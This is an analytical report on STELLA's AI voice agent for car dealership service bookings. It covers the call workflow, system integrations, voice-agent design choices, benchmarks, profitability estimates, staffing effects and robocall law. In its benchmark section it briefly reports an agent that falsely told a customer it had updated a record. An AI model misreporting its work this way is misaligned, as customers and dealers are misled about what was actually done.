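| Choose the repair codes | The dealership's code list and rules, the manufacturer's maintenance schedule | One code for each job |
| Check open times | Free slots and workshop capacity in the scheduler | Nothing, or a temporary hold |
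| Confirm and book | The customer's answer | The appointment, and usually a text message |
| Pass the call on, if necessary | Which employees are free | A summary or a message for the employee |

The software can start looking up the customer before she speaks. According to Telepathy Labs, the first version of the product answered on the first ring and used the caller's number to anticipate which car needed service. If the number matches one customer with one car, the software only has to ask whether she is calling about that car. If she is calling from work or shares a number with her family, it has to ask for her name, which is much harder to recognize over the phone than a yes or no.

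A repair code, also called an operation code or opcode, is a dealership's short label for a job, usually tied to the time the job takes and often to a price. FordDirect's *AI-Powered Customer Engagement Platform*, a page in a catalog for Ford dealers, describes STELLA as using dealer rules, opcodes, the brand's maintenance guidance and a scheduler. *STELLA Automotive AI*, from the service department software supplier myKaarma, puts the number of opcodes at more than 250. The oil change is easy to match to one of them. The squeal could come from worn pads or just from dust, so the right code is normally a brake inspection. If the agent picked the code for replacing the pads, it could reserve too much workshop time and lead the customer to expect a bill for work she may not need.

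The codes then determine which times the agent can offer. An 8:00 slot may be free but too short for both jobs, or the only technician who does brakes may already be booked all morning. Once the customer accepts a time, the agent reads the details back and enters the appointment in the scheduler. It can also change, cancel or confirm an existing appointment, according to myKaarma.

When a call needs a person, STELLA's software can transfer the caller, take a message or, if no employee is free, continue by text, according to FordDirect. VideoSDK's product listing also mentions a "whisper" function that gives the employee the caller's details before the transfer, so the customer doesn't have to start again. STELLA has said that its software manages "the majority of calls" without help, but has not given a percentage. Silko Honda, a dealership that uses the software, acknowledges that customers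 may prefer a live agent and offers them a recorded example of a call with STELLA.

### A misheard date

Suppose the software mistakes "Thursday" for "Tuesday". Later steps may not expose the error, because Tuesday is a valid day and the workshop has free slots. The agent offers Tuesday at 8:15, the customer murmurs "ok" while it is still talking, and the appointment goes into the scheduler, so she arrives two days late.

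A recent experiment shows that both halves of this failure are realistic. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta et al., 2026) tested three voice agents that negotiated freight prices. In 77 calls per agent, a program played the customer's side from 47 telephone-quality recordings of one speaker. The two agents that used separate speech recognition software had an error rate of 5 to 6% on all words but about 13% on amounts of money. The third, built on OpenAI's speech model GPT-Live, had error rates of 1.5% and 2.9%, respectively.

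As with amounts, one wrong word in a date or time changes the result. If an agent has an error rate *p* on each item and a booking needs a day and an hour, both are right with probability (1 − *p*)², assuming the errors are independent. At a 13% error rate, that is about 76%, so roughly one booking in four would contain an error before any check. At 2.9%, it would be one in 18. These numbers are only illustrative, since English weekdays may be easier or harder to recognize than Spanish prices, but they show why a low overall word error rate gives little assurance that bookings will be correct.

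In the same experiment, Popoca Moran and colleagues had the simulated customer say "ok" while the agent was speaking, as people often do to show they are listening. The two agents with separate speech recognition sometimes treated this as acceptance and registered an agreement, one in 3 of 15 calls and the other in 2 of 15. GPT-Live did so in none. The counts are too small to rank the systems, and all three ran with default settings that a developer could improve.

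A dealership's software can catch most such errors with simple checks. It can read back the weekday and date ("Thursday the 17th"), ask a direct question, and accept only an answer given after the question ends. A text message gives the customer a second chance to notice a mistake. A service advisor reviewing the next day's list could spot a wrong repair code, such as a pad replacement beside a note about a squeal, but would not spot a wrong day. STELLA has not disclosed which of these checks it uses.

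### Why the software must write as well as read

With read access alone, a voice agent can tell the customer that Thursday at 8:15 is free, but an employee has to type in the appointment afterwards. This takes time, adds a second chance for error, and leaves a gap in which someone else may take the slot. In Auto Remarketing's *STELLA integrates its AI digital voice assistant into Xtime's platform*, the main benefit that STELLA and Xtime, a scheduling product of Cox Automotive, claimed for their two-way connection was avoiding this manual entry.

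The most important of these connections came in October 2023, when STELLA gained read-and-write access to ERA-IGNITE and POWER, the two dealer management systems of Reynolds and Reynolds. Sands said in STELLA Automotive AI's *STELLA AI Integrates with Reynolds and Reynolds to Revolutionize the Dealer-Customer Experience* (2023) that the software could now "operate just like an employee at the dealership", entering data and managing opcodes as a service advisor would. The connection runs through the Reynolds Certified Interface program, which Reynolds uses to approve other companies' access to its systems. STELLA gained access seven months before Reynolds became a shareholder, so the investment was not a condition for access, though the early cooperation may have encouraged Reynolds to invest.

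Double booking is still possible with write access. While the customer considers the 8:15 slot, someone else may book it online, so the software has to either hold the slot or check again when it writes the appointment. Write access also makes the agent's mistakes matter more, because there is no employee retyping the booking who might catch them.

STELLA needs many connections because dealerships use many different systems. According to Martechvibe's *STELLA AI Partners with Dealer-FX*, Sands called the August 2024 connection to Dealer-FX's ONE Platform "a vital piece of our puzzle" and said it gave STELLA "vast coverage" of the North American market. UpdatePromise, another supplier, also advertises a read-and-write connection with STELLA. Toma's directory lists STELLA connections to five dealer management systems, five schedulers and two customer relationship management (CRM) systems, which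 hold sales inquiries. Such a listing doesn't show whether a connection lets the agent change and cancel appointments or only add new ones.

Solera, by contrast, sells STELLA's agent under its own product name, ServiceAgent AI. Launched in January 2024, it books, changes, cancels and confirms appointments through a dealership's scheduler or DMS. Solera already ran a call center for dealers, which by its own count took 2.2 million calls a year and made 7 million, and it presented the software as a complement to the center's employees. The arrangement lets STELLA reach dealerships without its own salespeople, though it presumably has to share the revenue.

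### Two ways to build a voice agent

The traditional design, called a cascade, chains three programs. A speech recognizer turns the caller's words into text, a language model decides what to do and writes a reply, and a speech synthesizer reads the reply aloud. The newer design uses a single speech-to-speech model, which takes in sound and produces sound.

#### Delay

In conversation, people most often answer within a fifth of a second. A cascade is slower because its steps run one after another, and because it first has to detect that the caller has finished. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, explain that the small program that does this cuts the caller off if it responds too early and makes the reply feel sluggish if it responds too late. Many speech-to-speech models still depend on such a program. GPT-Live, which Uberti and Malkani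 helped build at OpenAI, doesn't need one because it listens and speaks at the same time, which is known as full duplex.

The measured gain is smaller than this suggests. In Popoca Moran and colleagues' test, the typical wait for a real answer was 2.4 seconds with GPT-Live and 2.6 and 3.1 seconds with the two cascades. The difference between 2.4 and 2.6 seconds was within the margin of error. Each lookup in an outside system added about a second to the wait, whatever the design. A service call needs several lookups, so the speed of the dealership's scheduler may matter as much to the caller as the choice of voice technology.

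The gap was much wider in *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents on business calls. On a scale from 0 to 1 for the timing of replies, cascades scored between 0.28 and 0.58 and speech-to-speech models scored 0.82 or 0.83. The two results are compatible because a cascade's speed depends on its language model. Popoca Moran and colleagues used a small, fast model, while the cascades in *EVA-Bench* included larger models, and the more accurate ones tended to give callers a worse experience.

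A cascade can recover some of the lost time by guessing which lookup it will need and running it while the caller is still speaking. *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) cut the median wait on a mobile assistant from 5.8 to 4.6 seconds this way. More simply, a dealership's agent can use the caller's phone number to fetch the customer's record before she speaks.

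The survey *Voice Agents* (2026) points out that vendors may start and stop the clock at different points when they measure delay, so their figures need to be read with care. In Popoca Moran and colleagues' test, the software behind the two cascades reported waits 9% and 22% shorter than those the listener experienced.

#### Cost

OpenAI charges developers 5 cents a minute for GPT-Live-1, according to *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (OpenAI, 2026). The text model used for harder reasoning costs extra. Grok Voice 3.0, a competing model, costs 8 cents a minute, according to *Grok Voice 3.0 Launches With Improved Call Handling and Sub-Second Latency* (Levytam, 2026). A two-minute booking would cost 16 cents with Grok, and 10 cents plus the cost of the text model with GPT-Live-1. A cascade has no single price because the developer pays for each part and can replace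 an expensive one. At these prices, the voice model is probably a minor part of the cost of running a service like STELLA's, compared with installing the service at each dealership, maintaining the connections and supporting customers.

#### Control

The main advantage of a cascade is that every reply passes through text before the caller hears it. A developer can add a rule that blocks the words "you're booked" unless the scheduler has returned a confirmation. A speech-to-speech model may send the audio to the caller before the rule can check it. But a transcript loses tone and pacing, so a cascade may miss that a caller is annoyed or unsure.

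The two designs are becoming more alike. GPT-Live-1 handles the conversation but can pass reasoning and actions to a separate text model, and it supplies a transcript. A developer can then check an appointment before it reaches the scheduler, but can't check every word before the caller hears it.

### What STELLA has disclosed about its design

STELLA has disclosed very little about how its software handles a call. At the launch in 2022, Telepathy Labs described the technology only vaguely, as "multi-layered" conversational AI "with cognitive reasoning". The company has since added that it uses natural language processing, a general term for software that works with human language, and that it is "SOC-2 compliant". SOC 2 is a type of auditor's report on how a company protects its customers' data, and does not assess how well the software understands a caller.

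The 2022 product was almost certainly a cascade, because no speech-to-speech model on the market then could handle business calls. It came out nine months before ChatGPT, so it probably relied on older methods that sort each sentence into one of a fixed set of requests, such as "book" or "cancel", and then prompt the caller for any missing information. These methods are predictable but work badly when a customer wants two things at once or changes her mind.

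STELLA may have replaced all of this since. It has not said whether it now uses a large language model, whose model it is, or whether its agent is still a cascade. The transcripts it provides do not show whether it is a cascade, because speech-to-speech models supply them too. It also has not published its typical delay, its error rate on dates and repair codes, or a result on any public benchmark. Dealers can test some of this by calling another dealership that uses the software.

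The choice affects what the new investors bought. If STELLA rents its voice technology from a large AI company, its product improves whenever that company releases a better model, but so do its rivals' products. Its advantage would lie mainly in its connections and its knowledge of how dealerships schedule work. If it has built its own speech technology, it has to keep up with much larger companies in a very fast-moving field.

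### How often do voice agents complete a task?

The closest public evidence comes from customer service in other industries. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on 278 tasks: 114 for a retailer, 50 for an airline and 114 for a phone company. A language model with a synthetic voice played the customer. The agent received the company's rules and tools for looking up and changing records. It passed a task only if the company's database ended up in the correct state and it had told the customer what she needed to know.

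The three voice models completed 31 to 51% of the tasks with clear American speech and no interruptions, and 26 to 38% with accents, background noise, dropped sound and customers who interrupted. GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks in text.

Accents lowered scores the most on average, but the effect varied widely by model. On the retail tasks, xAI's model dropped 18 percentage points and Google's dropped only one. Bayside BMW's manager had raised concerns about accents before STELLA's first pilot, and these results are a reason for a dealership to test the software on its own customers' voices. The accents were synthetic, so the exact figures may not apply to real callers.

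Ray and colleagues also examined 91 failed conversations. The most common obstacle was identifying the customer, because agents got names and email addresses wrong even when the customer spelled them out. A dealership avoids part of this problem by recognizing the caller's phone number. A more worrying failure was that an agent could report success falsely. One told a customer that it had updated her address when it had not changed the record. At a dealership, the same failure could lead a customer to arrive for an appointment that was never booked.

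Newer models do much better, though how much depends on who runs the test. Sierra, which developed the benchmark and sells customer service agents, reported in its update *𝜏-voice* that the best voice model scored 30% in August 2025 and 67% in April 2026, when xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 led. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Grok only 52% on the benchmark, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a harder test with calls to banks, insurers, travel companies, healthcare providers and logistics firms, and a task in which the agent guides a pedestrian through a city. Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 again came first, with 49%.

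That same month, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a task success rate of 94.7% for the leading model in its own test. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 reached 91.5% in that test at its high setting, but only 43% in *DuplexWorld*, which used default settings. The settings may explain part of the gap, but most of it probably comes from differences in the tasks, so a success rate means little unless readers know what the agent had to do.

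| Model | Test | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | τ-Voice, run by Sierra | 67% |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | τ-Voice, run by Artificial Analysis | 52% |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | DuplexWorld | 49% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | Artificial Analysis' own test | 91.5% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | DuplexWorld | 43% |

The lead changed hands twice more in the autumn. In September, Google's Gemini 3.8 Live scored 82.6 on Artificial Analysis' overall index of speech models, ahead of GPT-Live-1 at 81.5, Blake (2026) reported in *Google Gemini 3.8 Live Scores 82.6% in Speech AI*. A month later, Grok Voice 3.0 overtook both, Riley (2026) reported for the technology news site SiliconANGLE. The index is a weighted average of reasoning, customer service tasks, users' preferences and task success, according to *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, the Chinese edition of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard,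 so the 82.6% in Blake's headline is not a share of completed tasks.

An ordinary service booking is easier than most of these tasks because it has few fields and rules, and the caller and the dealership want the same thing. A well-built agent should therefore complete a much larger share of bookings than the 49% in *DuplexWorld*. The benchmarks are a better guide to harder calls, such as one from a customer who disputes a bill while trying to move an appointment. Transferring those calls quickly to an employee is still the sensible design.

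### From service bookings to outbound calls

STELLA's products have moved from one narrow task on incoming calls toward contacting customers on the dealership's behalf. Service Booking, launched in February 2022, does the job in the example above. Receptionist followed the same month and covers the whole dealership. It asks "How can I help you?" instead of playing a recorded menu, then answers common questions, routes the call, books an appointment or takes a message that it sends to staff by email or text. This is harder in that callers could want anything, but many only need to reach the right person.

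Appointment AI, which Reynolds and Reynolds introduced with STELLA in January 2025, also books service appointments but has closer access to the dealership's data. It uses Spark AI, Reynolds' shared data store, to recognize returning customers, and Reynolds and Reynolds says it accounts for the workshop's capacity when scheduling them. Reynolds and Reynolds' *Appointment AI* promotes it as a fix for double bookings and for appointments that never reach the schedule.

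One dealership group had Appointment AI running in four stores within two weeks, according to the Reynolds and Reynolds customer story *Vaughan Automotive Streamlines Service Across Four Stores with Appointment AI*. In a second Reynolds customer story, *Jones Junction Enhances Service with AI Without Replacing People*, another group describes starting slowly and then expanding the tool to book service, body shop and sales appointments online. Its staff still monitor and adjust the AI, so the software saves labor on the phone but adds some supervision.

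The next step was to follow up on sales inquiries, known in the trade as leads. STELLA AI's *Purpose Built to Drive Dealer Revenue*, a page in Nissan's enrollment program for dealers, describes how the software collects new leads, estimates how likely each person is to buy, plans a series of messages, contacts the person by voice, text and email, and reports the results to the dealership. The dealership's staff always have the first 24 hours with each lead. This protects salespeople from competing with the software for their best prospects, but it is in tension with STELLA's promise of shorter response times, since a buyer who hears nothing for a day may have gone elsewhere.

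STELLA had also tried outbound marketing before Catalyst, launching AutoPilot in January 2025 with two marketing companies, Dealer Funnel and Client Command. The Auto Channel (2025) reported that AutoPilot sent messages to a dealership's existing customers and to "conquest" customers, people the dealership hoped to win from competitors.

Auto Remarketing reported that the newest product, Catalyst, builds on the technology for incoming calls and is meant to create demand for service and bring back inactive customers. Telepathy Labs had already raised the idea in 2022, when it spoke of "proactive and personalized voice calls" to set, confirm or change appointments.

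An outbound tool contacts customers instead of waiting for them to call. It might search the DMS for customers whose last repair order is more than a year old, remove those who already have an appointment, and contact the rest, provided the dealership has any consent the law requires. Once a customer responds, the steps for choosing the repair code and the time are the same as in the example. STELLA has not said how Catalyst selects customers, how often it tries to reach them, or how much of the contact is by phone.

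Outbound contact depends more on accurate records than answering the phone does. If the DMS still lists a car that the customer sold last year, a customer who calls in corrects the mistake in one sentence. An outbound agent using the same record calls someone who has no reason to talk to the dealership, and it may make hundreds of such calls before an employee notices.

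## Does it pay for a dealership?

The software may pay for itself, but no published result shows that it does. STELLA and its partners have reported how many appointments the software books and how callers rate it. Neither number measures how many of those customers the dealership would have lost without the software, which determines the extra profit. A rough calculation suggests that the software could earn a dealership more than it is likely to cost if the dealership misses a fifth of its service calls, but some dealerships probably miss far fewer.

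### What STELLA's customers have reported

The most detailed results, which are also the oldest, come from Telepathy Labs' launch announcement in February 2022. The company reported that, eleven months after the pilot began, Bayside BMW was scheduling over 400 service appointments a month "with STELLA's help". The software managed over 60% of the service calls to the dealership's BDC, and over 75% of customers rated their calls 9 or 10.

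The software may have booked all 400 appointments itself or only some of them, and "managing" a call could include transferring it to an employee. Customers who hung up as soon as they heard a machine probably never rated the call. Telepathy Labs did not say how many people gave ratings, or how customers had rated the human staff. The results are also nearly five years old, and the software has probably changed a lot since.

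Solera advertises an average satisfaction score of "80+%" for ServiceAgent AI, its version of STELLA's agent. The page has no date, sample size or description of the survey. An average score can't be compared with a share of top ratings, so the two figures don't show whether customer satisfaction with the software has risen or fallen since 2022.

The best newer result comes from Vaughan Automotive, a four-store group that uses Appointment AI, which Reynolds and Reynolds built with STELLA. In an undated customer story, Reynolds reports that the product created roughly 1,200 appointments in one month, or about 300 per store. That is substantial, given that the average franchised dealership writes about 1,350 repair orders a month, according to the National Automobile Dealers Association's *2025 Annual Financial Profile of America's Franchised New-Car Dealerships*.

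But Vaughan already had 17 BDC agents and a system for dealing with missed calls, so the agents would presumably have booked many of the 1,200 appointments anyway. Vaughan also set the software to offer 15- and 45-minute slots, which filled gaps in the schedule that customers normally couldn't book online. That suggests some extra business, but the story doesn't give the number of appointments that came from those gaps.

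STELLA's own claims about profit are vaguer. When the company connected its software to Xtime's scheduler, it quoted Sands as saying that early users reported "heightened profitability", but gave no figure. Maroone's testimonial in the 2026 announcement has no figures either.

None of these accounts compares the dealership's results with those of similar dealerships that lacked the software, or with its own results a year earlier. None reports how many callers gave up on the software or how many appointments led to a repair order.

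### Do dealerships miss one call in three?

The sales argument for voice agents is that dealerships miss calls. When Reynolds and STELLA presented Appointment AI in January 2025, they said "nearly 1-in-3 phone calls go unanswered" at dealerships, the vast majority of them to the service department. Digital Dealer's *NADA 2025* (2025), which carried the announcement, credits the number only to "an industry study".

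The Reynolds claim most likely comes from a connection rate, the share of callers who reach an employee. Car Wars, which tracks dealerships' calls and also sells a voice agent, puts this rate at 63% to 65% and says its trends have been steady for three years, according to CBT News' *Why dealers are missing 30% of phone opportunities*. At that rate, slightly more than a third of callers don't get through. However, no document links the Reynolds claim to Car Wars, and another call-tracking company may have produced a similar number.

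Published estimates of how well dealerships handle service calls differ widely. Car Wars tracked about 53 million service calls in 2025 and counted 19 million, or 36%, as missed opportunities, according to CBT News' *Car Wars CEO Stephane Ferri on fixing the industry’s biggest communication gap*. For the first half of 2026, Car Wars found that 59% of service callers were connected, CarDealershipGuy News' *Dealership phone connections improve but millions of high-intent calls still go uncaptured* reported. CallRevu, a competitor, reported that dealerships answered 94% of service calls in the same six months (F&I and Showroom's *Auto Dealers Have Some Phone Homework* (2026)). Its sample was also large, at 35.7 million inbound calls to all departments, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *CallRevu Releases Mid-Year 2026 Benchmark Report*.

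| Data from | Period | What counts as a failure | Share of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marchex | 2017 | Any call unanswered or abandoned | 19% |
| Car Wars | 2025 | Service call missed | 36% |
| Pied Piper | 2025 | Test caller to service hangs up without being offered an appointment | 9% |
| Car Wars | First half of 2026 | Service caller not connected | 41% |
| CallRevu | First half of 2026 | Service call not answered | 6% |

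The 6% and 41% figures probably differ mostly because companies define a missed call differently. If a receptionist picks up and transfers the caller to a service advisor's voicemail, one company can count the call as answered and another as missed. In the 2025 Car Wars data, 53% of missed service calls ended in a voicemail and 29% ended when the caller hung up while on hold. The "1-in-3" claim is therefore roughly right, if anything a little low, if a missed call is one where the caller didn't reach someone who could help, but far too high if it is one that nobody picked up.

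The Car Wars numbers for 2026 are also inconsistent. CarDealershipGuy News reports 44.4 million inbound calls, 32% to 36% of them about service, and 3.4 million missed service calls. That is 21% to 24% of service calls, not the reported 41%. The article's count of missed sales calls, 6.5 million, fits the 41% rate much better, so someone may have swapped the two counts.

Two older or smaller studies fall in between. Auto Dealer Today's *Study Finds Major Gaps in Call-Handling Performance* (2017) reported that Marchex, a call analytics company, examined 8 million calls and found just over 19% unanswered or abandoned. Pied Piper has people pose as customers and phone dealerships. In its 2025 test of large dealer groups, published through Business Wire, 9% of service callers hung up without being offered an appointment, down from 13% a year earlier. This test is a useful check because it doesn't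 depend on a phone system's definition of "answered", but large groups may handle calls better than small dealerships do.

Claims about time on hold are even less reliable. According to the January 2025 announcement, nearly 70% of customers put on hold for less than 30 seconds hang up. According to a later article by Reynolds and Reynolds, more than half hang up after more than a minute on hold. Taken literally, these figures would mean that customers become more patient the longer they wait. The first claim may be a garbled version of a more plausible one, that most customers who hang up do so within 30 seconds. In CallRevu's data, only about 3% of service callers hang up. Figures for the length of the wait also differ widely. CDK Global's *Missed Dealership Phone Calls Are Costing You Customers* (2026) gives an average of 9.3 minutes for dealership service, whereas Pied Piper's callers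 waited more than two minutes only 2% of the time.

The case for the software is stronger outside opening hours, when a voice agent doesn't have to outperform an employee. Reynolds and Reynolds says 27% to 35% of all calls come in then, though again without naming the research. If that is roughly right, CallRevu must either exclude most of these calls from its 94% or count some that no employee answered.

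### Where Numa's $1.17 million comes from

In August 2026, Numa, one of STELLA's rivals, announced that the average dealership loses an estimated $1.17 million in revenue a year from missed service calls. Numa's own earlier data contradict this. In Digital Dealer's *Numa Releases 2024 Industry Trends in Auto Service & Repair* (2024), the average dealership missed 158 appointment calls a month and one at the 75th percentile missed 216. Numa valued each call at $450, the estimated revenue from a repair order:

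- Average dealership: 158 × $450 × 12 = $853,200 a year
- Dealership at the 75th percentile: 216 × $450 × 12 = $1,166,400 a year

The $1.17 million figure therefore applies to a dealership that misses more calls than three quarters of the others. The mistake may have come from Numa's blog post *Stop Losing Millions a Year*, which says that service departments "on average" miss "up to 216" appointments a month.

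Even $853,200 is too high an estimate of what software could recover. It is calculated as if every missed call were a lost repair order and nobody called back, booked online or changed their mind. It is also revenue, from which the dealership still has to pay for parts and technicians. And the data come from nearly 600 dealerships that use Numa's product, many of which probably bought it because they were missing calls. *The True Cost of Missed Calls in a Dealership*, a later guide from Numa, multiplies missed calls by a conversion rate, a step missing from the $1.17 million calculation.

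Ratchet+Wrench does the same as Numa in an example based on CallRevu's report, in which a shop with 1,500 calls a month cuts its hang-ups from 2.5% to 1.6% and earns an extra $6,450 a month. That is about 13 more answered calls at $500 each, so each of those callers would have to become a paying customer.

### A break-even example

A more careful estimate has to follow the missed calls through to extra visits. Suppose a dealership receives 1,500 service calls a month.

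| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed calls | 20% of 1,500 | 300 |
| Callers who want an appointment | 50% of 300 | 150 |
| Appointments the software books | 60% of 150 | 90 |
| Customers who would not have come otherwise | 50% of 90 | 45 |

NADA's data for 2025 give average sales of $494 per customer repair order, including parts. Morningstar's *US Auto Dealer Landscape Q2 2026* (2026) puts the gross margin on service at 45% to 55%, so the gross profit is between $222 and $272 per order. At the midpoint of $247, an extra 45 visits a month bring in about $11,100 in gross profit.

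STELLA does not publish its price, and according to myKaarma, dealers have to ask its sales team. If the subscription cost $3,000 a month, the dealership would gain about $8,100 a month after paying for it and would break even at 13 extra visits. Before the subscription, the additional gross profit would be about $133,000 a year. For comparison, parts and service at publicly traded groups earned an average gross profit of $5 million per dealership in 2025, according to CBT News' *Dealers turn to fixed ops as vehicle sales soften*.

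The estimate of extra visits is a product, so a 10% error in any factor changes it by 10%. The least certain factors therefore add the most uncertainty to the estimate. The next table changes one assumption at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Assumption | Less favorable case | Monthly gain | More favorable case | Monthly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls missed | 6% | $300 | 41% | $19,800 |
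| Missed callers wanting an appointment | 25% | $2,600 | 75% | $13,700 |
| Share of those the software books | 40% | $4,400 | 80% | $11,800 |
| Customers who would have come anyway | 64% | $5,000 | 34% | $11,700 |
| Gross profit per visit | $222 | $7,000 | $272 | $9,200 |
| Subscription per month | $6,000 | $5,100 | $1,500 | $9,600 |

The share of missed calls affects the result far more than any other assumption. With CallRevu's figure of 6%, the dealership barely breaks even, and with Car Wars' 41%, it gains almost $20,000 a month. The price matters much less within this range, so it makes sense for a dealer to count missed calls before negotiating the subscription. If the first four assumptions all take their less favorable values, the software produces about three extra visits a month and the dealership loses $2,200.

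Some of these ranges have better support than others. Numa's guide uses 25% for the share of missed callers who want service and calls it conservative. The 40% and 80% for completed bookings are guesses, because STELLA has not published its rate. The range for customers who would have come anyway is based on the Car Wars data for 2026, in which 66% of service customers who couldn't reach anyone never called back and 34% did. Dealerships also followed up 46% of missed calls. If they followed up with 46% of the customers who never called back, and every follow-up saved the visit, they would have kept 64% of these customers without the software. The true share could be higher, since a customer who doesn't call back may book online or drive in.

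On the same assumptions, Numa's figure of 158 missed appointment calls a month would mean 47 extra visits a month and about $140,000 in gross profit a year, roughly an eighth of $1.17 million.

#### When the example fails

The workshop needs room for the extra cars. If its technicians are already fully booked, an additional appointment pushes another customer to a later day or another garage. The dealership then gains little from answering more calls and could lose the full cost of the subscription.

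The example also assumes that the software takes only calls that staff would have missed. Many dealerships let it answer first, which puts the other 1,200 calls at risk. CallRevu found that 31% of service calls end in an appointment, which would mean 372 appointments from those calls. If the software permanently lost 9% of these customers, because they disliked it or it misunderstood them, the dealership would be worse off. STELLA's missing figure for abandoned calls is therefore very important, and a cautious dealer might start with evenings and overflow calls.

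However, the calculation omits later purchases. Tim Pohanka, chief operating officer of the Virginia dealership group Pohanka Nissan Hyundai, says in *Your next oil change is becoming a bigger part of car dealers' business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that service customers are more likely to buy another car from the same dealership. Some of that difference would exist anyway, because people who like a dealership go there for both service and cars. But even a few additional car sales a year would help pay for the software.

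### What experiments outside car retailing have found

Randomized experiments show that software can handle a structured conversation well, but the results depend heavily on why the person is on the phone.

The closest large test of a modern voice agent took place in recruitment. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work, and 17% more people still employed after 30 days. Of the applicants given a choice, 78% picked the AI.

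The result is encouraging for STELLA because a first job interview, like a service booking, follows a known list of questions. But a job applicant has a stronger reason to stay on the line with a machine than a driver who needs a repair and can call another garage. The AI interviewer also didn't have to find a free slot in another company's scheduler.

Outbound calls look less promising. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from software or employees. The software sold as much as proficient employees and four times as much as inexperienced ones when it didn't disclose that it was a machine, but purchases fell by almost 80% when it disclosed this at the start of the call. The technology was much older and customers have since become more used to AI, so the drop might be smaller today. Still, the experiment is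 a reason to doubt that a tool such as Catalyst will do as well with people who didn't ask for a call as a booking agent does with people who want an appointment.

The best independent evidence from car retailing concerns written inquiries. Testers for Pied Piper's *Infiniti Dealers Rank Highest in 2026 Web Lead Response Study* sent questions through the websites of 3,290 dealerships. Customers received what Pied Piper counts as a perfect response more than half the time, twice the rate of five years earlier. The company credits AI and automation for the improvement. But when the AI needed a person to step in, questions were twice as likely to go unanswered. The AI may not have caused this difference, since Pied Piper did not assign the software at random and questions that need a person are presumably harder. The result still suggests that the handover from AI to staff is a weak spot, and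 phone calls need handovers too.

A dealership could settle much of this itself by sending a random half of its service calls to the software and the rest to staff, then comparing how many callers in each half have a repair order a month later. In the break-even example, 45 extra visits from 1,500 calls is a rise of three percentage points. To detect a rise from 31% to 34% by the usual statistical standards (80% power at the 5% level), the test would need about 3,800 calls in each half. One dealership would take five months to collect that many, and a group of ten would take about two weeks. Several of STELLA's investors are dealership groups that could run such a test, but none has published the result of one.

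### What happens to the BDC staff?

STELLA's backers say the software moves people to other work. In 2023, Keith Style of The Presidio Group said it lets dealers "redeploy staffing to other customer-facing areas". Bayside BMW and Vaughan both describe moving BDC staff from answering calls to making them, and Vaughan adds that the software "didn't replace our team". These accounts are plausible, but they were published by vendors, who have good reason to reassure the managers whose departments will use the product. None gives the number of BDC employees before and after the software was introduced.

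The time saved on bookings alone is modest. According to Car Wars, an employee needs 4 minutes and 38 seconds to schedule a service appointment by phone. At that speed, Vaughan's 1,200 automated bookings would have taken about 93 hours a month, a little over half of one full-time job in a team of 17. For a single store with 300 bookings, the saving is 23 hours. At $1,619 a week, NADA's average pay for dealership employees, those hours are worth about $940, and BDC agents probably earn less than the average. The software also saves time on calls that don't end in a booking, so the full saving is larger. Even so, a dealership that pays $3,000 a month would probably need extra visits as well as saved hours to make money on the software.

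Jobs could also disappear without anyone being dismissed. Before Vaughan adopted the software, its purchase of a fourth store, in California, had made it hard to cover all incoming calls without overtime. A growing group in that position can keep its current team and hire fewer people later. This would look like redeployment in a customer story but like lost jobs in employment statistics.

Savings are not yet visible across the industry. Presidio's survey of dealership finances for the second quarter of 2026 found that personnel costs had risen by about 2% and made up nearly 38% of gross profit, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Dealership Profits Decline* (2026). George Karolis, Presidio's president, said of dealers' technology investments that "savings aren't showing up in the numbers yet". The admission is notable because Presidio raises money for STELLA. However, the survey is weak evidence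 about voice agents because personnel costs cover all employees, including salespeople and technicians, and their share of gross profit also rises when profit on car sales falls, as it did that quarter.

Redeployment also depends on having other work for staff to do. If Catalyst takes over much of the outbound calling too, the remaining work will mostly be calls that software handles badly, such as complaints, billing disputes and calls from people who insist on speaking to a person. Those calls need experienced staff, but probably fewer people.

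## What rules apply when software calls or records customers?

Federal robocall law requires a dealership to have a customer's consent before software with an artificial voice calls her cell phone, but not before the software answers a call from her. The law therefore had little bearing on STELLA's first products, which answered the phone. Dealerships that use Catalyst, which contacts inactive customers, are subject to the law and could owe damages of at least $500 for each unlawful call. Answering calls also carries legal risk, mainly from state laws on recording.

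### When an artificial voice needs consent

The main federal law is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA). According to the text on the government's GovInfo site, it is unlawful to "make any call" using "an artificial or prerecorded voice" to cell phones and certain other kinds of numbers without the called person's prior express consent, except in an emergency. The ban doesn't apply when a customer phones the dealership, even if an artificial voice answers, because the customer is making the call.

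AI-generated voices count as artificial under the act. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which writes the rules under the act, established this in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), a ruling released on 8 February 2024 with immediate effect. Before the ruling, a caller might have argued that a voice agent was neither a recording nor the kind of artificial voice Congress had in mind, because Congress wrote the act long before software could hold a conversation.

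Robocalls with AI-generated voices remain legal under the same restrictions as those with other artificial or recorded voices, as the law firm Wiley pointed out in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024). The FCC (2024) had overstated its ruling a day earlier, when it announced in the headline of its news release that it had made AI-generated voices in robocalls "illegal".

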